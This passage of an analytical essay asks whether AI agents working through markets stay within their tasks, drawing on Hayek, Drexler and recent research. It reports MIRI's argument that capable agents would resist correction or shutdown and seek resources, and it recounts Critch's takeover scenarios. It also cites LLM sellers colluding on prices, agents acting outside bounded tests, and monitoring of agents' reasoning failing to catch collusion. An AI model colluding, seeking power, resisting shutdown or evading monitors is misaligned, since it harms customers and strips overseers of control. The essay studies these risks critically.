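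The recent case for specialization mostly fits this division. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop pursuing general intelligence and aim for systems that quickly learn to exceed people at any important task. One of their arguments is that training a model on several tasks can make it worse when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. They doubt that a system that predicts protein structures and also folds laundry could match a specialist at protein prediction.

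Advocates of specialized services also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin tosses, and any rule that predicts the third toss from the first two is right for exactly four of them. No rule is better than another across all eight. But if most real sequences repeat the same result, the rule "same as last time" does well on all of those. The theorem shows that a learner has to make assumptions about the world, but the same assumptions may suit thousands of real jobs, so it is weak evidence against general models.

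AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues. It achieved dramatic gains because its makers designed and trained it for that one task. It also supports Hayek's side better than any shopkeeper does, since it is a machine that set a new standard in its field without a model of harvests, prices or people. But a prediction does not change a protein's shape, as it might change a rival's prices, and AlphaFold does not have to decide what to do with its answer.

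Even Goldfeder and colleagues want their specialists to start from broad knowledge. They recommend learning general facts from large amounts of unlabeled data and using world models for planning, so that a system can learn new tasks quickly. Such a system might do only one job at a time, but it could learn many others. Confining it to one job would depend on keeping learning separate from performance, as Drexler proposed.

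AI agents have begun to blur that separation. Shah had warned about systems that learn or plan while they work, including those with memory that lasts beyond one task. An agent that runs a vending machine for a simulated year learns which suppliers are honest and what customers will pay, and has to use this later. Even if the underlying model stays fixed, the agent's behavior in December depends on what it recorded in March. Testing the model before release can't cover everything the agent will learn.

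Multi-agent systems look more like Drexler's economy, with one agent dividing a job among others that search, write or check. But these agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so they lack the independence that Drexler relied on when he proposed using some services to check others. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three, but three copies with the same blind spots might let through one in ten.

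Drexler was right that companies would sell AI largely as services for particular jobs, but mostly wrong to expect a separate, specialized system behind each one. A translator that knew only languages could not run a business even with a bank account, whereas a general model asked to translate may be able to. The main things keeping the general model to translation are its training, its instructions and the tools it has. The model behind Luna could already discuss shopkeeping, and a credit card and employees let it spend money and direct people's work.

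## Whether AI could gather the knowledge that Hayek called dispersed

The general models that now run shops and translate letters learned most of what they know from text. The dispersed knowledge Hayek described is harder to gather because the people who have it seldom write it down. If an AI could gather it, that AI could choose whether to rely on prices, and a rival with a broader model of the world might do better than one that relied on them. If no AI could gather it, modeling the whole world would be impossible as well as unnecessary.

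### Three readings of the knowledge problem

Writers on the knowledge problem often have only one of three difficulties in mind. Suppose a planning board wants to divide a country's tin among a million workshops. It might know exactly what each workshop can do with tin but be unable to work out the best division in time. It might have plenty of computing power but no way to learn what a million managers know about their own furnaces. Or the best use of the tin might be a product that nobody has tried to sell, so nobody could report it.

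| Reading | What the board lacks | How AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Time to work out the plan | Faster computers solve the problem directly |
| Collection | Facts and skills that are scattered among many people | By learning from records, sensors and recordings of people at work |
| Discovery | Facts that nobody has until someone tries something | By predicting which trials are worth running, or running them more cheaply |

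### What faster computers change

Lange took Hayek's objection to be about computation. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he recalled that Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins had thought it impossible in practice to solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy in balance. Lange's own scheme from the 1930s had avoided the equations by having a planning board adjust prices through trial and error. He wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He considered the market a slow calculator that can overshoot or never settle, and that makes some people richer and others poorer while prices adjust.

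He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the market for consumer goods would still have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He didn't explain how the board would obtain the numbers in the equations, which is the difficulty Hayek had stressed.

Lange's optimism about computing holds up for the simplest kind of plan. Suppose an economy makes 10 million products and the board wants to know how much of each to produce to meet a known demand. Solving those 10 million equations by the textbook method takes about 21 years on a computer that does a trillion operations a second. But if each product needs only about 50 others as direct inputs, the board can start with a guess and correct it 100 times, which takes the same computer about a tenth of a second. Choosing the best among many possible ways of making everything is harder. Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union,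 Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), treats that choice as a question of computational complexity, the study of how the work grows with the size of a problem. If the work grows with the cube of the number of goods, a thousand times as many goods takes a billion times as much work.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planning program with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. The program uses a table of what each sector needs from the others. Suppose a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal and a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel. To deliver 95 tons of steel to customers, the economy must make 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal, because the mines use 5 tons of the steel. The program makes this calculation for every sector, using estimates of demand that are off by about 3%. In the markets,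 140 firms set their output according to the profit they expect, and prices adjust over ten rounds. One market also has extra hedging against shortages.

A separate part of the simulation scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution. Across the first ten economies, the planning program's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the market with hedging. The program also did best in five more economies, under every set of weights tried, and a search found no conditions in which a market beat it.

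Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for central planning. The simulation assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and none can enter them. Only the planning program uses the table of inputs. It also receives an average of the local information that Hayek thought a center could not easily get. The program puts essential goods first, which the scoring rewards, but the markets have no such rule. The code also always sets the program's violations of people's rights to zero.

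The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, which Fernández Salguero states in a heading: "Computation is not the binding constraint." His program solved a 2,600-sector version of the input calculation in eight milliseconds. But the table of inputs was already in the computer, so the test did not address the problem of collecting it.

### Skills that people cannot report

Part of that problem is that much local knowledge is tacit. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, translated from a 1968 lecture, similarly says that people's useful skills are mostly not ones they could "recite in detail or report to a government agency." He meant the ability to notice certain conditions, which people can use once they learn from prices what others want.

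The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues any more than a pianist could list the angles of their fingers. A planning board would not learn what she knows by sending her a form.

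An AI might learn it without a form, by watching thousands of such meetings and finding out which loans went bad. Driving is a precedent, because cars now drive themselves even though Polanyi thought that no theory about cars could replace a driver's skill. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that driving takes place in a physically constrained setting, while the manager is interpreting a person within a community she knows. It adds that someone has to decide what to record. An AI can't learn from the handshake if the bank keeps only the transcript and the accounts.

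This is a fair objection to any particular set of records, but it doesn't show that better records would be useless. The AI also only needs to predict bad loans as well as the manager does, not reproduce her perception, and it might do so from facts she never looks at, such as the payment histories of a million similar firms.

The law professor Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, argues that calculation has long been replacing intuition. Chess programs overtook grandmasters, fast computers wiped out the price gaps that traders used to spot by instinct, and baseball teams began to choose players with statistics. None of this required anyone to extract the intuition first. Epstein still accepts Hayek's case for decentralization, because each team or trader can decide whether to use a hunch or a computer. He denies only that the hunch must win. So an AI may outperform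 Hayek's "man on the spot" without collecting what he knows, and it may do so inside an ordinary market.

### Facts that nobody has yet

Hayek's 1968 lecture focuses on the difficulty of discovery. He says it would be absurd to hold a race or an exam if we already knew the result, and he thinks the same is true of competition in business. Competition has to find out which things are goods and which are scarce, although economists often assume a given quantity of scarce goods.

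The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, went ahead over the objections of everyone else at the company. More survey data wouldn't have helped, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed. The essay concludes that prices result from people risking their own money on such guesses, so an AI that replaced trading would destroy the source of its own information.

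The example supports decentralization less than it seems to. One man at the top of a large company overruled his staff, as a central decision-maker does. He needed the freedom to put the product on sale and see who bought it, and a chain of shops run by a single AI could run trials too. Suppose each trial of a new product costs $2,000 and one product in twenty succeeds. The chain should expect to spend $40,000 per success. If the AI can pick products that succeed one time in ten, the expected cost falls to $20,000. Better prediction makes discovery cheaper, but the chain still has to run the trials. The advantage of separate owners is that they can try things the AI would have rejected.

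Hayek conceded that society could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available in one place and someone could enter it into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge the market by that standard because nobody knew how to reach it, and he instead compared the market with the other methods people actually had. An AI that collected much of this knowledge would be a new method, and the comparison would have to include it.

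The claim that even a superintelligence needs prices therefore has two meanings. An AI with complete data would still need numbers to represent scarcity, as Hayek's imaginary single mind did, but it could calculate them itself. To find out what people will pay for something new, an AI needs real customers, and using the prices that other people's trials have already produced would often be cheaper than running its own.

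### Headquarters and the café manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out what would happen within firms if AI made local knowledge easy to collect. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the people who run two of its cafés. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They later bargain over the proceeds, and each person's share depends partly on what they could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café and its ovens could carry on alone, so she has more to gain from getting to know her customers.

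Central ownership has an advantage when the cafés' decisions affect each other. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's value that she could get working alone, compared with working with headquarters on her own café. In the rule that divides the proceeds, what she can do alone has three times the weight of what she can do with headquarters. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more if

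λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can also be the better arrangement below that threshold, because it strengthens headquarters' incentives.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to model Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. They assume that a café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge, and that she can't hand that knowledge over. Headquarters would therefore gain nothing by owning the café, while the manager would lose her fallback. From this they prove that the managers should own the cafés.

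AI makes two changes to the model. The first is that her knowledge becomes something headquarters can own along with the ovens, for example as a detailed record of what each customer buys, and the original condition applies again. The second is that headquarters can process more information. If it has *N* cafés but can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

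With 100 cafés and α still at 20%, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers eventually chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across industries, firms that spend heavily on information technology have tended to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

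This evidence fits the predictions but is a weak test of them. Most of it predates modern AI, and retailers can also grow through mergers or by buying in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume the two changes and support them with a survey of AI progress, but grant that AI may do badly in rare situations with little data. In their model, headquarters directs only its own cafés. It would still buy coffee beans at the market price. So even if they are right, the result is an agent that models a hundred neighborhoods, which is far less than the whole world.

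The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, that the knowledge could move in the other direction. In a franchise, headquarters has much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the local work is often written down in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a large company could afford before, and she might then leave the franchise. In the model, AI would raise α, the share of her effort's value that she could get alone. If α rose from 20% to 80%, λ would have to exceed 3.4 instead of 1.6 to meet the two-café condition.

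Goldfarb says this depends on many people having access to powerful AI, which he expects to spread quickly, as personal computers and phones did. He also doubts that a model of who should own a café supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had noted that knowledge could also flow outward from the center, but thought that central control would still prevail where decisions were closely linked. So the disagreement is partly about how closely linked decisions are, which probably differs between a café chain and an electricity grid.

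### Who would hold the knowledge

In a Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu calls "AI socialism", the hope that AI will make central planning work, a superficial challenge to Hayek. He doubts that an AI could do all the market's calculations, and even if it could, he would worry about giving one authority so much power. He points out that lack of information did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin knew enough, and used what he knew to take as much grain as he could.

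Acemoglu thinks Hayek's argument faces a more serious difficulty in the market economy. If a few companies build the leading AI systems, a large share of humanity may get its information from the same model, which would make people's knowledge less dispersed. He suggests that keeping knowledge and decisions decentralized may now require regulation. When he wrote in 2023, he saw Google and Microsoft as the leaders. More companies compete now, which weakens his prediction.

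### Planners that predict one another

Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that no AI could ever plan an economy because it would have to track the relevant thoughts of every participant in real time. This requirement is too strong. Individual differences often average out, as they did among the thousands of tin workshops, and a planner can then predict the total without modeling anyone's mind.

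Robson and Tosi's more interesting objection is that if many companies use AI to make plans, an AI that planned the economy would have to predict those AIs while they were predicting it and one another. The two conclude that this makes the task impossible.

They are right if the predictions have to be exact. Suppose two AIs each try to simulate the other in full. The first must simulate the second's simulation of the first, which contains another simulation of the second, and so on, so no finite computer can finish.

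Approximate prediction can be much easier. Suppose two AIs import coffee, and each does best by importing 60 tons minus half of what the other imports. If the first expects the second to import nothing, it imports 60 tons. If it expects the second to have foreseen that and cut back to 30, it imports 45. Each further round of reasoning about the other's reasoning changes the answer by half as much as the round before, so the next amounts are 37.5 and 41.25, and later ones get closer to 40. Each AI can stop after a few rounds or calculate the 40 directly.

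In other situations the rounds never settle. Suppose one AI wants to place a large order when its rival isn't watching, and the rival wants to be watching when it does. If the buyer seems likely to choose the morning, the rival will watch then, so the buyer should choose the afternoon, but then the rival will switch too. The buyer's best plan is to choose at random, and even a rival with a perfect copy of its program would learn only the odds of each choice. Epstein expected computers to make traders better at working out how others will respond, which is probably true of the coffee importers but wouldn't help much here.

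An AI that gave orders to all the others would not face this difficulty, because it wouldn't have to guess their plans. Robson and Tosi allow for something like this by making an exception for a society in which nearly everyone lets their AIs synchronize. Their objection therefore applies to an AI that plans around others it doesn't control, including any AI that merely trades.

Independent AIs are part of the world, so if they can't be predicted exactly, no agent can have a complete model of the world. In that case, the whole-world modeling argument can establish only that a capable AI needs an approximate model. Rivals still give an agent a reason to broaden its approximate model, mainly when they are few and large enough to move the price.

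## Whether an agent that works through markets stays within its task

Suppose Hayek's reply succeeds completely, and an AI runs a cannery better than any person could while knowing only its machines, its stock and a few prices. That the AI needs so little knowledge doesn't show that it will leave the rest of the world alone, because that also depends on what it aims at and what its actions do.

An agent can have a broader model of the world than its job requires, as the language models that ran vending machines did. It can also have a broad model and never use it to plan, like Drexler's translator. And an agent with a tiny model of the world can still cause harm far away.

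### Knowing, influencing and affecting

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers definitions that help distinguish these things. It represents a decision as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and end in the agent's score. A variable has value of information if the agent could score higher by observing it before deciding. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its score by influencing that variable. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable and on to the score.

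One example is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and scores a point for each click. The posts affect her opinions, which affect what she clicks on. The system can therefore score more points by changing her opinions, although its designers only wanted it to choose posts that suited the opinions she already had.

The same questions apply to the tin and coffee firms.

| Outside the firm | Does knowing about it raise profit? | Does influencing it raise profit? | Does the firm affect it? |
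|---|---|---|---|
| A frost in Brazil, for an importer who can wait | Yes | She can't influence it | No |
| The tin price, for one buyer among 100 | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| The tin price, for the only buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fishery downstream of the furnace | No | No | Yes |

The whole-world modeling argument concerns only the first of these questions.

An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that a control incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from control over a variable, whereas intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. A less capable recommender might never discover that changing opinions helps it meet its objective. Its incentive is still worth knowing about, because a more capable version is more likely to discover this.

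### From an order to a rice field

An AI agent that buys tin for a cannery orders 90 tons more than last year. It knows the price, the delivery date and the broker. The broker buys from a smelter, which buys from whoever has ore to sell, and the extra demand raises the price slightly. Suppose that for each 1% rise in price, mines produce 1% more and other buyers use 0.5% less. The mines then supply 60 of the 90 tons, and other buyers give up the remaining 30.

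Suppose the new ore comes from a mine above a valley of rice farms, and the mine washes its waste into the river. If each of the 60 extra tons of tin spoils $2,000 worth of rice, the farmers lose $120,000. If the cannery earns $500 on each of its 90 tons, it gains $45,000. The price covered the mine's wages and diesel but not the rice, so neither the agent nor the broker had any sign of the damage.

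As with the fishery, the agent can do its job without knowing about the damage. If its makers score it on the cannery's profit, it would buy the same 90 tons even if it had a full report on the valley. An agent trained to avoid harming strangers would need the report, because it couldn't avoid harm it didn't know about. In that case a narrow model makes the agent less safe, unless someone else makes up for the missing knowledge by taxing or banning the mine's waste.

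Human buyers cause the same kind of harm every day, so any agent that trades will have some effects outside its task. Confinement depends more on how large those effects are and whether the agent has a reason to cause them deliberately.

### Why success gives an agent reasons to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measured how far a firm that runs an algorithm can change the people who use it. For each action *f* that the firm could take, they compare each person's behavior without the action, *z*(*u*), with their behavior after it, *z_f*(*u*). The firm's performative power is the largest average change that any of its actions could cause:

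P = max over *f* of the average over people *u* of dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))

Suppose a video site's most influential change to its rankings would shift the time an average viewer spends on cooking videos by 12 minutes a day. Measured in minutes a day, the site's performative power is 12. A site whose viewers ignore its recommendations has a performative power near zero.

The measure matters because a firm can improve its predictions either by learning what people do or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Suppose half of the site's viewers watch for 60 minutes a day and half for 20, and the site can't tell them apart. Its best forecast is 40 minutes for everybody, which is always wrong by 20. If the site can get them all to watch for 20 minutes, a forecast of 20 is always right. A rival that learned to tell the two groups apart would predict equally well but would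 need to know much more about its viewers.

So an agent may need little knowledge because it has made its surroundings simpler, whereas Hayek's manager adjusts to conditions he can't change. Hardt and colleagues liken a firm that only learns, without steering people's behavior, to a price-taker. They proved that a firm's performative power, its ability to change people's behavior, limits how much it can gain by steering, provided that small changes in behavior cause only small changes in the firm's losses. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a firm without this power as "confined to optimizing its objective against current conditions."

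The more resources an agent has, the more reason it has to steer prices and rules. The only buyer of tin gained by holding back its orders, while one buyer among 100 gained almost nothing. The same is true of rules. Suppose a levy costs $1 for each ton of imported coffee, and a $100,000 campaign has one chance in five of ending it. An importer of 5,000 tons can expect the campaign to save it $1,000 in the first year. An importer of a million tons can expect to save $200,000, which is more than the campaign costs, but to run the campaign well it has to understand legislators and newspapers. An agent that starts out like the shopkeeper, with little reason to steer, can therefore gain one by succeeding at its job.

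Language models have found ways to raise prices when profit is their goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments in which agents competing for profit divided up markets or colluded without explicit agreement. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the instructions of two selling agents to increase their profit. The agents learned to keep their prices steadily above the competitive level, and they continued to do so in test markets with different demand. Their aims stayed within their task, since a seller is supposed to make money, but customers who paid more might still object.

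*The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends this reasoning by arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. In a large and surprising world, an agent completes long tasks by anticipating obstacles and persisting when its plans fail. Hayek's "man on the spot" does the same when he replaces a supplier who lets him down. But people who try to correct the agent or switch it off are obstacles too, and money and influence help with almost any goal. MIRI therefore expects AI systems far more capable than people to seek control over resources whatever their goals are. It also doubts that developers could reliably give such a system the goal they intended, so the system might not be pursuing its assigned task.

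Stockfish, a leading chess program that MIRI uses as an example, keeps working to win whatever its opponent does, but it considers only legal moves, so persistence alone doesn't lead it to act outside the game. An agent with money and an email account has no such limit. It also matters whether the task has an end. An order for 500 shafts is complete when the shafts arrive, but an instruction to make as much money as possible is never complete, and more power always helps to carry it out. MIRI's conclusion is much more plausible for agents with open-ended goals and a wide choice of actions than for a purchasing agent with one order to fill.

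### Many agents, each doing its job

Even if no agent seeks power, the agents' combined effects can be bad for everyone. For example, 100 farms might sit above one underground lake, each with an AI agent that decides how much to irrigate. An extra pump earns its farm $10 a day but lowers the water level, which costs each of the 100 farms 30 cents a day. Adding a pump therefore gains a farm $9.70 a day, so every agent adds one, and each farm ends up earning $10 a day more but losing $30, a net loss of $20.

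The agents have followed their instructions, and their ignorance didn't cause the problem. Even with a perfect model of the lake and all the other farms, each agent would add the pump, because its farm would be $9.70 better off whatever the others did. A charge of $30 for each pump, or an agreement not to add any, would solve the problem.

Sellers in a market can also drive prices too low, the opposite of what a cartel does. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes markets in which language-model sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. It compares these markets to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs, each acting rationally, together set off a market collapse.

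In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined such a process for the whole economy in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that makes better decisions than their managers do, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Their goods are cheap, so nobody can easily show in court that customers have suffered. By the time people agree that these companies are working against people's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

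In another of Critch's versions, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. A fourth takes months instead of years, as trading software buys computing power and then factories. All four end the same way because competitive pressure to produce more drives them. Critch compared this with a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Making one company's AI safer might therefore achieve little unless the pressure on all of them also eases.

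In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks tuned to whatever produced good business results in the early days. Some of the harm may therefore come from individual systems with the wrong goals, and the story doesn't show how much harm competition would do without them. The irrigation example shows that competition can do harm by itself, but not that the harm would go as far as extinction, since farmers who can see the lake falling have good reason to agree on a limit.

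*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose influence over economies and governments. It argues that these serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that lives on oil revenue instead has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would lose much of their reason to serve people, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

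Prices would not prevent this. Suppose a family can pay $1,500 a month for a piece of land and the owner of a data center would pay $4,000. The land goes to the data center. Even if the family's income has fallen because AI now does its work, the price still works as Hayek described, moving land to the use for which buyers will pay the most. Buyers with little money have little effect on the price.

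### The case that institutions would hold

Defenders of markets can argue that competition limits what any one agent can do. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues found that two firms offering identical services could be enough to leave each with no performative power. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports similar limits among language-model sellers. Two patient sellers, which gave weight to future profits, set prices about 22% above the level expected if each responded only to the other's current price. The markup was 36% with three sellers, but fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. A patient seller paired with a short-sighted one raised prices by only about 10%, and language models couldn't sustain collusion against a simpler kind of learning program.

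This is encouraging evidence about prices, as long as the sellers are numerous and not all alike. It does much less to answer Critch or Kulveit and colleagues. In their accounts, competition drives companies to hand decisions to AI, so adding competitors would make matters worse.

Law and liability deal with some harms that competition does not prevent. A court could make the mine pay for the spoiled rice, which would have much the same effect as a tax on its waste. The law can also make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an honest deal earns a firm $2,000, while a dishonest one earns $5,000 if undetected and loses $10,000 if detected. Cheating then earns more on average only if the chance of detection is below 20%.

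An owner can also limit what the agent may spend and which tools it may use. A limit of $500 a day prevents large mistakes, and an agent that buys so little has little to gain from moving a price or changing a law. For routine purchases this is probably the simplest protection. It is weaker against harm done by thousands of agents that each stay under the limit. *Agent Bazaar* also describes single agents posing as many sellers, which a limit on each account wouldn't stop. Messages cost almost nothing, so a spending limit doesn't keep an agent from persuading people. In 2026, AI agents working on bounded tests acted on computer systems outside those tests.

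Owners also have reasons to raise the limits, because a higher limit can bring more profit and each good month makes it look safer. An agent that earns 10% on what it spends makes its owner $50 a day under a $500 daily limit, and would make $5,000 a day under a $50,000 limit if the return held up.

The broadest reply is that ambitious people have always wanted more than their jobs gave them, and many understood politics and finance very well, but institutions have usually contained them. In 1980 Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, held so much silver that they could move its price. The exchange restricted buying with borrowed money, the price collapsed, and the brothers could not meet their debts. The Hunts had the knowledge and the incentive to steer a market, but a change in the rules stopped them.

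In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition and political conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and fear of AI might likewise provoke a backlash long before AI dominated the economy. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest possibilities, so his argument shows that events could go more than one way but doesn't establish that people would win the conflict.

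*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them unless AI systems came to own property. Governments could tax any money AI systems earned. The reply also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control and repeated chances to make agreements. A gradual process would give them time to respond, and they could get advice from truthful AI systems if developers had learned to build them.

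This is a good argument that some people would keep their power, but a much weaker one that most people would. The reply accepts that economic power could become highly concentrated, and that the argument fails if AI systems are seriously misaligned, meaning they don't pursue what people want. A worker without shares would have little protection, because the owners could make agreements among themselves and leave her out.

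### Whether the record carries over to AI agents

Institutions contained the Hunts under conditions that might not hold for AI agents. The brothers traded at a human pace, so the exchange had time to change its rules. They also needed brokers and lenders, who could refuse to help them. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs police and officials, who may disobey orders or join a coup. An AI that could hand work to copies of itself would depend on fewer people who could refuse.

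Cheating is harder to detect when there are more deals. Suppose an agency can examine 5,000 deals a year and recognizes every dishonest one it examines. It would catch half of the cheating among 10,000 deals but only 0.5% among a million, far below the 20% needed to deter the dishonest firm described above. The agency could raise the penalty instead, but the firm would have to lose about $595,000, rather than $10,000, to be deterred from cheating for a $3,000 gain. Many owners could not pay that, so the law would have to require insurance or a deposit.

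Greater capability weakens the comparison further. An agent that understood the rules better than the people who enforced them could find legal ways around them or hide what it was doing. MIRI argues that trade wouldn't protect people from such an agent either. Two parties can both gain by trading even if one is better at everything, but the stronger party will prefer trade only as long as it gains more that way than by overpowering the weaker one. People stopped relying on horses once they had cars. This objection applies mainly to systems much more capable than people, and has little bearing on a purchasing agent that a regulator can still understand and switch off.

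The markets that constrain people may also work less well when the traders are AI agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, the kind of market in which Vernon Smith's students had done well, and found that prices approached the competitive level less reliably than they did with human traders. In another experiment, reviewed in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, only strict enforcement by an institution curbed collusion among the agents. Many of these tests involve only two agents and fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about an economy with millions of agents.

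Some features of AI agents make enforcement easier. An inspector can test the same agent in thousands of invented situations before its release, which is impossible with a person, and can keep a complete record of its messages afterward. The agency in the example could also use AI to examine all one million deals instead of 5,000. If that raised the chance of detection above 20%, the original penalty would be enough again.

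This would help only if the inspectors could recognize what they were looking for. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and Park in which monitoring the reasoning AI agents wrote before acting failed to catch their collusion. Inspectors could still check prices, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* recommends, since high prices hurt customers whatever reasoning produced them. But prices would not reveal the spoiled rice or a campaign to change the law. Someone would have to look for those, and would need to know a good deal about the world outside the market.
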